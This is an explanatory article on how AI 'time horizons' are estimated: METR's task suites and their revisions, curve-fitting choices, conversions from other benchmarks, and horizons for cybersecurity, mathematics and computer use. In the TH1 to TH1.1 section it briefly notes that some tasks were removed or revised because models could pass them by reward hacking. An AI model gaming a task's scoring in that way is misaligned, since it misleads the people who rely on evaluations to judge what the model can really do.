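An agent with a 50% success rate falls somewhere between having an even chance on every task and always succeeding on half of them while always failing on the other half. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

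This makes "80% success" ambiguous. The post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from an 80% chance on a random task of that length. An agent that always fails a quarter of the tasks of a certain length can't reach 80% on a random one, even if it reliably completes typical ones. The post says METR uses roughly the first meaning. But METR fits one curve to all the tasks, with no term for tasks that are unusually hard for their length, which seems closer to the second.

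### What a time horizon does not mean

A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work on its own. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person eight hours in an hour or two. Another agent may run for two days and still fail at a task a person could do in twenty minutes.

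METR wants long tasks to be hard to divide up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. The total amount of work does not determine a task's length. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies of a model could share the work.

A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that an agent can do. An agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do half of what employees do in a working day. Employees know their projects better than METR's testers know the test tasks. They also do much more than software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different. Many jobs involve other people and produce work that no program can check automatically. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear rules for success, so they are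 tidier than most paid work.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

On TH1, Kwa and colleagues estimated 50% horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

New models soon became too capable for the suite to measure well. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and only 14 took eight hours or more, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). TH1.1 has 31 tasks of that length. METR built it by adding 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removing 15 and revising 53. Many of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or were easy to pass by reward hacking.

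METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. It published both values for seven of them, shown here in minutes with their 95% intervals:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
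| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

All the new estimates lie inside the old intervals except the one for GPT-4 1106, which is just below the old lower limit. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the intervals show how much a horizon could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but 102 of TH1.1's 228 tasks came from TH1 unchanged. With that much overlap, the two estimates should be closer together than the intervals suggest.

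The changes also follow a pattern. The weakest models moved down and the stronger ones moved up, which stretches the scale. On TH1, GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's, and on TH1.1 it is 61 times as long. The 29 months between the two releases therefore contain 4.7 doublings on the old suite and 5.9 on the new one, although the models are the same. METR's trend for the best models shifted in the same way:

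| Models released since | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changed, partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and used their TH1 values in both columns. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers TH1.1 the better suite and accepts that what it measures has changed a little.

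The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times on TH1.1. However, METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1, compared with 6 of 14 in TH1, and the rest are guesses.

METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78 and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0. These differences are partly due to chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold and prompts suited them. On the TH1.1 tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons with either system. METR concludes that the new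 tasks and random variation caused most of the changes between TH1 and TH1.1.

### The March 2026 correction and other assumptions

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fitting method had penalised steep slopes, a form of regularisation that made every curve a little too flat. A strong agent succeeds on most of the tasks, so most of its results are on tasks shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made the horizon too long. Weak agents have most of their results on tasks longer than their horizon, and the penalty tended to make their horizons too short. The penalty also generally lowered 80% horizons for all models.

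Removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had therefore exaggerated the gap between old and new models, though by much less than the uncertainty in any one estimate.

In its March note, METR tested how much other choices matter, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time. The table shows the results for some of these choices. A few of the values are calculated from percentages in the note.

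| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit after the correction | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Same slope for all agents | about 8 hours 20 minutes | about 1 hour 35 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | about 50 minutes |

The agent in the third row never fails a short task, which would make it better than the real Opus 4.6, yet its 50% horizon is three hours shorter. This happens because the curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, while real agents occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success reduces the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%. Maximizing the likelihood therefore flattens the curve, which then crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. As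 a result, occasional failures on very short tasks can lengthen an agent's reported 50% horizon.

METR tried about ten other ways to relate success to task length. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on any task, and others used moving averages instead of a formula. The time horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. Most alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon than the standard fit, and many gave a longer 80% horizon.

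To compare the methods, METR repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the agent's results on the missing family. Using the same slope for all agents gave the best predictions. This suggests that much of the variation in slopes between agents is noise. If so, reversals like the one in the earlier example, where an agent leads at 50% and trails at 80%, would often be noise too.

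The last row of the table shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it shortens Opus 4.6's by 40%. Opus 4.6 did far better on RE-Bench than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, with success rates on four of the tasks rising from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR notes that the model is particularly good at optimisation problems, which RE-Bench tests. The high scores appear to be real, but the model's 12-hour horizon depends heavily on this one type of task.

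METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, one that could change the estimated horizon by a factor of about two in either direction for many models. It is less sure about the effect of errors in the human times, and very tentatively estimates that correcting them would shorten Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%.

### Reaching the end of TH1.1

The alternative estimates for Opus 4.6 all lie inside its published 95% interval, but that interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice as long as any task in TH1.1, so it comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR does not take the 12-hour figure literally and describes the suite as nearly saturated.

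On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1.

The formula shows why. With a slope of 0.87, agents with horizons of 16 and 32 hours have these expected success rates:

| Human time of the task | 16-hour horizon | 32-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 65% | 77% |
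| 16 hours | 50% | 65% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 51% |

On tasks of eight hours or more, the two agents' success rates differ by 12 to 15 percentage points. TH1.1 has 31 such tasks, so the stronger agent should complete only about four more of them. Four tasks that are scored too leniently, or that happen to suit a particular model, could make that model's horizon look twice as long. The human time for most of these tasks is also an estimate. Even the weaker agent succeeds on more than a third of 30-hour tasks, so the suite has no tasks hard enough to show where its success rate falls to near zero.

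METR's page also left out some frontier models. METR prioritises tests that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI, and one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. When it added Mythos Preview, it had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### The November 2026 update

METR released TH2, a new version of its tasks, on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present TH2 alongside other evidence on whether public models could accelerate AI research. They conclude that the relevant capabilities are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The appendices cover how METR estimated task difficulty and timed people, diagnostics for the time horizons, and the modelling method for another measure, MCI.

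The new tasks should take people far longer than the original ones, and more of them are open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models do worse on judgment tasks than on coding.

Longer tasks address the main weakness of TH1.1. At the slope used above, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on about 17% of 100-hour tasks, so adding such tasks would show how its success rate falls beyond the horizon. But timing five testers for 100 hours each on a single task would take 500 hours, a fifth of the total for all the human attempts in TH1. A suite with many tasks of this length would therefore have to rely even more on estimated human times than TH1.1 does.

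Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 changed GPT-5's horizon by 55%, even though the two suites share most of their tasks. A larger change of tasks could shift the scale more. Comparisons between models should use a single version of the suite, as with editions of the ECI.

A doubling time is also hard to interpret without knowing the suite version and the years the estimate covers. Newsroom America reports that the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, but Kwa and colleagues estimated about seven months for the period since 2019. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR estimated on TH1.1 for models released since 2023.

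## Turning other benchmarks' scores into time horizons

METR's time horizons cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Extending them to every other field by timing people would take thousands of hours of skilled work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tried a less laborious method, converting scores that other organisations had already published. It covers nine benchmarks, including mathematics contests, science questions and computer use, and adds an estimate for Tesla's self-driving software. METR chose benchmarks with public scores for many frontier models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people.

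### From an overall score to a horizon

METR first estimates how human times vary across the benchmark, then fits the same kind of curve as for its own tasks. If people often fail a task, METR divides the time they take by their success rate. A 30-minute task that half of them fail then counts as an hour, which is how long it takes on average if one person after another tries until someone succeeds. METR made this adjustment for OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, and for two mathematics benchmarks. It did not adjust the times for its own suite, where many testers failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as a lack of expertise or effort. The software horizons may therefore be too short compared with the others.

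The next step is to allow for lucky guesses. The chance of guessing correctly, c, is 1/4 on a multiple-choice question with four options and zero on most questions with free answers. It is 1/1000 on the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The usual form of this correction is:

expected success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon / human time)))

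On four-option multiple-choice questions as long as its 50% time horizon, a model should score 62.5%, because it can solve half of them and guesses correctly on a quarter of the rest.

The last step depends on how detailed the published results are. If they are reported by task, or by groups such as easy, medium and hard, METR finds the horizon and slope that make the results most likely. A single overall score is compatible with many combinations of horizon and slope, so METR assumes a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, the average on its own TH1 suite. It then finds the horizon at which the average expected success over all tasks equals the score. Only one horizon fits, because a longer horizon always raises the expected score.

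Suppose a benchmark has three equally large groups of tasks, which take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes, and guessing never works. An agent scores 60% overall. With a slope of 0.6, a horizon of 36 minutes gives expected success rates of 85%, 62% and 33% on the three groups. These average 60%, so the agent's horizon is about 36 minutes. If the agent scored 90%, its horizon would be about 6.4 hours, with expected success rates of 98%, 93% and 80%.

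The table shows what happens to these horizons if the true slope is half or twice the assumed one.

| Slope per doubling | Score of 50% | Score of 60% | Score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 minutes | 54 minutes | 66 hours |
| 0.6 | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 6.4 hours |
| 1.2 | 20 minutes | 31 minutes | 2.4 hours |

The slope doesn't affect the horizon of an agent that scores 50%, because that horizon equals the middle task length. If an agent scores 90%, its horizon lies beyond the longest task, and the slope determines how far beyond. Converting high scores is therefore unreliable when the slope is a guess. As in other item response models, small errors in the score also change the result more when the score is high. With a slope of 0.6, three extra percentage points lengthen the horizon from 36 to 43 minutes for an agent that started at 60%, but from 6.4 to 10.3 hours for one that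 started at 90%.

Separate scores for the three groups would help, but telling different slopes apart takes a lot of tasks. For an agent at 90% overall, the expected success rate on the 80-minute tasks is 84% at a slope of 0.3, 80% at 0.6 and 73% at 1.2. METR warns that its shortcut can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, and recommends it only when no breakdown of the results is available.

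### Where the human times came from

Few benchmark developers have timed people as carefully as METR does, so the study uses whatever it could find.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | hard science questions | average of two experts' times for each question |
| MATH | contest mathematics | METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | harder contest mathematics | estimated share of a three-hour exam |
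| LiveCodeBench | competitive programming | Kwa's typical times when practising for job interviews: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | real software bugs | annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| OSWorld | desktop computer use | length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | tasks on websites | recordings of people doing the tasks |
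| RLBench | simulated robot manipulation | length of demonstrations |
| Video-MME | questions about videos | length of the video |

The times for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who already knows the code, which METR's own testers did not. METR's maintainers were much faster than its contractors, so the same bug could count as a half-hour task on SWE-bench Verified and as several hours of work on METR's benchmark.

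The correction for human failures can affect task lengths more than the solving times do, and it accounts for most of the range in human time on the AIME. Kwa assumed that the longest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest. If the times are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and add up to the exam's three hours, the first question takes about 5 minutes and the last about 24. He then divided these times by the estimated success rates of a strong contestant, which fall from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. The last question therefore counts as a task of about four hours, which is longer than the exam.

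### The results in 2025

The best models' 50% horizons on software, science questions and mathematics contests clustered between roughly 50 and 200 minutes, and were doubling every two to six months. METR concluded that its own software tasks, with a horizon of about 100 minutes at the time, were not an outlier.

Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Inaccurate clicking may explain part of this gap, since OSWorld reports it in more than 75% of sampled failures. But WebArena agents also did poorly, even though they can read a page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot.

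Self-driving needed a different calculation because drivers report how far a car goes between disengagements, when a human has to take over. METR converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This falls to 50% at t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that has a disengagement every 100 minutes on average therefore has a 50% horizon of about 69 minutes.

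By this measure, Tesla's system improved much more slowly than the AI models in the study. Its time horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for models on Mock AIME. The Tesla data come from a website that combines surveys with figures from tracking apps, and drivers may use the system mainly where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the necessary figures, so the result describes Tesla's product rather than the best self-driving technology.

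METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. However, benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, so the study may have favoured fields with fast progress. The domains it omits could have very different horizons. Epoch AI cites chess, where a similar analysis would have put the horizons of early 1990s AI systems at hours or days, although that estimate relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time.

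### Checking the shortcut

METR tested its shortcut on benchmarks for which it also had detailed results. On its own software suite, horizons calculated from overall scores alone were always within a factor of two of the original estimates and usually within 25%. But this is the most favourable case, because the assumed slope of 0.6 is the average for that suite.

On LiveCodeBench, the shortcut made progress look too fast. Success falls much more steeply from easy to hard problems there than between tasks of similar lengths in METR's suite. METR calculates that the two slopes would be equal only if hard problems took about 40 times as long as easy ones. Kwa estimates 8 minutes for easy problems and 40 for hard ones, a factor of five, which implies a slope of around 1.4 per doubling. Setting the slope at 0.6 instead converted the high score of OpenAI's o4-mini into a much longer horizon than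 its detailed results support, as in the example above. The error could also come from the human times, which METR does not fully trust.

The shortcut also produced faster growth on GPQA and AIME. METR attributes the AIME result to missing scores for models from early 2024. It attributes the GPQA result to the unusually flat curves of the strongest models, but those should produce slower growth, because assuming a slope of 0.6 when the true slope is lower makes a high-scoring model's horizon too short. The two GPQA estimates also used scores from different sources, which may better explain the discrepancy.

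### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon has little meaning if an agent does about as well on long tasks as on short ones. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 on it. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.25, or 1.28. An agent that succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks would still succeed on 27% of the 16-hour tasks, compared with 8% at a slope of 0.6. Its 80% horizon would be 47 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so the choice of success rate would change the horizon more than most differences between agents would.

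Video-MME failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups are 1 and 45 minutes, the slope is only about 0.15. Extending the curve to 50% would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although the longest videos last an hour. Video length is also a poor estimate of the time a person needs to answer, because they can skip to the relevant part.

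To test whether irrelevant footage was the problem, METR used CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to answer the question. It ran GPT-4o mini on all 3,000 questions. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, with a 95% interval from a drop of 2.1 to a rise of 0.3. METR suspects that longer footage does not take more steps to answer questions about.

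Price is no better as a substitute for human time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with what the client paid. This surprised METR because the jobs seem to require skills similar to those in other software benchmarks. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" from such data and prefers to report the share of the money an agent would earn.

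The relationship between human time and model success can also be weaker for stronger models. On GPQA Diamond, human time predicted GPT-4 Turbo's success well but Gemini 2.5 Pro's only weakly. The questions that strong models still get wrong may have faulty answer keys or be difficult for reasons unrelated to length. METR dropped individual models' results when the relationship was too weak, so some of the best models have no horizon on this benchmark.

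### Cybersecurity since 2025

The first time-horizon estimate for hacking came out at almost the same time as METR's study. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) tested models on five benchmarks with tasks estimated to take experts between half a second and 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, while METR's horizon for software was then well over an hour. Horizons for hacking were doubling about every five months.

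Much of that gap may have come from the human times. For many tasks, Peters relied on "first blood" times from hacking contests, which record how long the fastest team took. A typical expert would need longer, and Peters agreed in a discussion that this could explain a significant part of the gap. Peters's follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), lists other weaknesses: each model had only one attempt per task, many of the time estimates were AI-assisted guesses, and all the longer tasks came from contests.

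In 2026, Lyptus Research repeated the exercise with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of roughly three hours with a budget of two million tokens. Clark (2026) gives the figure as 3.2 hours in *Import AI 452*. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. An increase from six minutes to 3.2 hours is five doublings, which would take more than two years at 5.7 months each. The two estimates are less than a year apart, so part of the increase must come from differences in the tasks and human times.

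The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports 80% time horizons on its own set of cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, more than a third of the human times were measured while experts did the tasks, and the rest are expert estimates. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, whereas three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Leaving out any single model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

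AISI puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks at 16 minutes. METR's 50% horizon for the same model on TH1 was two to three hours, depending on the software used to run it. If the model's 80% horizon on TH1 is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, as in METR's earlier results, it would be about 20 to 40 minutes, or about one to three times as long as AISI's.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which it considers low. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them. AISI's horizons therefore measure performance within a fixed token limit, and those for the newest models depend on extrapolating a curve past 12 hours, the length of the longest task.

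### Mathematics and the choice of human solvers

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) shows how much a time horizon can depend on which solvers' times are used. Project Euler is a website with problems that require both mathematics and programming. For each problem, it publishes how long after release each of the fastest solvers submitted the right answer. Holmes and Schmitt used 50 recent problems and 3,840 attempts by AI models. They took the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human time for each problem, because late solvers may have started late.

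GPT-5.4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 4.3 hours (90% interval 2.7 to 10.1 hours). The best models' horizon had doubled about every 75 days over the previous year. The table shows how the horizons change with the number of human solvers included.

| Fastest solvers included | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 5 | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
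| 20 | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 50 | 107 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

Every row uses the same model answers. Including 50 solvers instead of one makes the average human time about 12 times longer, but GPT-5.4's horizon grows fortyfold because the fitted curve also becomes flatter. Gemini also overtakes Opus. The formula hardly matters by comparison. When Holmes and Schmitt assumed that success decays exponentially with human time, GPT-5.4's horizon was 4.1 hours.

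Scaffolds can also change the result. GPT-5 had a horizon of 34 minutes on its own and 86 minutes in an agent built for Project Euler. Such agents could submit several answers and learn whether each was right, which the plain model could not do.

Another way to handle unreliable or missing human times is to reverse the conversion. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses AI models' performance on tasks to predict how long the tasks take people. It estimates that frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, have a time horizon of about two hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%. METR's 50% estimate for Opus 4.5 was more than five hours. The reverse method can give horizons on benchmarks that no person has attempted. But because it infers a task's length from models' failures, its results aren't evidence that length causes those failures.

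### Computer use and the remaining gaps

OSWorld scores are now so high that the horizon the shortcut gives depends heavily on the slope. Epoch AI puts the median human time at about 112 seconds, and METR's correction for failed human attempts raises this to 155 seconds. If every task took that long, the 42.5% that led the leaderboard in 2025 would correspond to a horizon of just under two minutes at a slope of 0.6. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. That score converts to 17 minutes at a slope of 0.6, but to nearly two hours at 0.3 and less than seven minutes at 1.2.

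The much longer tasks in the benchmark's successor offer a way to choose between these estimates. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) introduces 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, based on time ranges given by two annotators for each task. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them in its best configuration. The paper groups the tasks into five bands by length. If typical lengths in these bands are 30, 65, 110, 150 and 240 minutes, the three conversions of the old score predict the following results:

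| Slope | Horizon from OSWorld-Verified | Predicted score on OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 minutes | 52% |
| 0.6 | 17 minutes | 21% |
| 1.2 | 7 minutes | 2% |

The prediction from METR's assumed slope is close to the actual score. Some of this is luck, because the two benchmarks differ in their tasks and scoring as well as in length. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation predicts a score between 17% and 21%, but the model completed only 13%.

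The drop from 83.5% to 20.6% is therefore about what a 15-minute horizon implies, and does not by itself show that the longer tasks are difficult in some new way. XLANG Lab is more sceptical about horizons for computer use, arguing that trends from software carry over only partially because many tasks that people finish quickly, such as closing a pop-up that keeps moving, remain hard for agents. The published results by task length can't settle this, because all the success rates are below 25%. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is therefore shorter than most tasks in the suite.

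The table compares the 2025 horizons with the later ones. The computer-use figures come from the calculation above, and the 2025 software figure is METR's TH1.1 estimate for o3.

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | 50% horizon in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software (METR) | 2 hours | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Cybersecurity | 6 minutes (Peters) | about 3 hours (Lyptus, Claude Opus 4.6) |
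| Mathematics | 34 minutes (Project Euler, GPT-5) | 3.4 hours (Project Euler, Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Computer use | 2 minutes | 17 minutes (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The gap between cybersecurity and software horizons has mostly closed, from a factor of 20 to about four. Better estimates of human times probably account for part of that, and a factor of four is well within the range that the choice of human solvers produced on Project Euler. Computer use has improved about as fast as software. Its horizon was about 60 times shorter than software's in 2025 and is now about 40 times shorter, but that change is too small to mean much because the slope is a guess.

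For self-driving, METR still refers readers to its 2025 study. If Tesla's system kept doubling its horizon every 20 months while software horizons doubled every 131 days, the ratio of software to self-driving horizons would more than quadruple each year.

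## How closely human time tracks difficulty for AI agents

Every time horizon depends on a rule for converting human minutes into difficulty for an AI agent. Under METR's rule, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. Difficulty may rise faster over some ranges of task length than over others. Tasks that take humans equally long can also differ a lot in difficulty for agents, and some of the human times are wrong.

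### A curve in place of the straight line

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the straight line on METR's TH1.1 data, which by then covered 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The two statisticians, from UC Berkeley, started from the version of METR's method that uses one slope for all models, since it had predicted new results best in METR's own comparison. They then allowed the line to bend:

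log-odds of success = capability − slope × f(log₂ human time)

Here f is a spline, a smooth curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others but never slopes downwards. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one for each model, and these predicted no better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian use the same f for all 26 models, so every model's results help determine its shape.

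The fitted curve rises in a close to straight line for tasks under two minutes and over half an hour, but is nearly flat in between. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes three minutes.

On such a plateau, a small gain in capability moves the horizon a long way. Suppose each doubling of human time adds only 0.2 units of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, but one unit elsewhere. The range from 2 to 30 minutes spans 3.9 doublings, so it adds about 0.8 units. An improvement that would lengthen a horizon by a factor of 1.7 elsewhere would then raise it from 2 minutes to 30. The 0.2 is invented, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude from the real curve that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

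They do not identify a cause for the plateau. All the tasks on it come from HCAST, so it may be a quirk of that suite. People may also spend several minutes reading instructions and finding their way around a project, which lengthens a short task without making it harder for a model.

A second version of the fit gives each task its own difficulty, which can lie above or below the curve, and lets tasks from the same family deviate together. It also gives repeated attempts at a task less weight, because their results tend to be similar. If attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases, but they do in 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks.

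To check the curve on new tasks, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. They used four scores, two for the predicted success rates and one each for the 50% and 80% horizons. For an 80% horizon, a failure on a shorter task adds 0.8 points and a success on a longer one adds 0.2, so the total is lowest when the horizon is where success falls to 80%. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both curved versions did better than the straight line in all 12 comparisons.

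Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For most models, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest ones the straight and curved versions are nearly the same. The plateau therefore changes the time horizons of older models more than those of recent ones.

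### What METR's horizons measure

The fit also gives each model a capability, which is a plain item response score with no conversion into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian put these capabilities on METR's scale with a formula that has two adjustable constants, u and v:

minutes = 2^(u + v × capability)

Nguyen and Fithian chose the constants that brought the rescaled capabilities closest to METR's published horizons. The R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.996. If horizons are evenly spaced over eight doublings, from four minutes to 17 hours, that R² means the rescaled capabilities typically differ from METR's horizons by only about 10%. The horizons they calculated from the same fit were further from METR's.

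The reason is how each method converts capability to minutes. With a straight line, the logarithm of a model's horizon is its capability divided by the slope, so the two differ only in units. With a curve, the conversion takes another step, which makes a large difference on the plateau. The straight-line method still gets capability about right, because the estimate depends on results from all the tasks and only some of them lie on the plateau. But it then converts capability to minutes using a line that the tasks on the plateau do not follow.

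This makes METR's published figures look more like capability scores expressed in minutes. The order of the models and their steady growth still hold, because both are already present in the capability estimates. But a model with a published horizon of ten minutes may not succeed on half of the tasks that take people ten minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also found that success rates at every task length differ less between a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon than between models separated by similar jumps elsewhere on the scale. Where human time is a poor guide to difficulty, they suggest plotting capability itself, although that gives up the unit that makes time horizons easy to understand.

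Both measures summarise the same attempts at the same tasks, so their match does not independently confirm that either is right. The match was not guaranteed, though, because a more strongly curved relationship would have prevented it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than those in TH1.1, and a straight-line fit would not reveal a new plateau among those longer tasks. METR's TH2 has longer tasks, but it came out a month after their study.

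### Typical tasks and random tasks

The curve describes only the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss estimated the spread around that average by giving each task its own difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 22.

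Because of this spread, the 80% horizon for typical tasks is longer than the 80% horizon for tasks picked at random. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, and its log-odds of success fall by 1.5 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of difficulty. Suppose also that, at every length, a third of the tasks are typical, a third are as hard as typical tasks five times as long, and a third are as easy as typical tasks a fifth as long.

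| Human time | Typical tasks | Harder tasks | Easier tasks | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 50% | 8% | 92% | 50% |
| 48 minutes | 80% | 26% | 98% | 68% |
| 24 minutes | 92% | 50% | 99% | 80% |

At 120 minutes, the effects of harder and easier tasks on average success cancel out. On shorter tasks, the harder ones lower the average more than the easier ones raise it, because success on the easier ones is already close to 100%. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 48 minutes for typical tasks but 24 minutes for randomly chosen ones.

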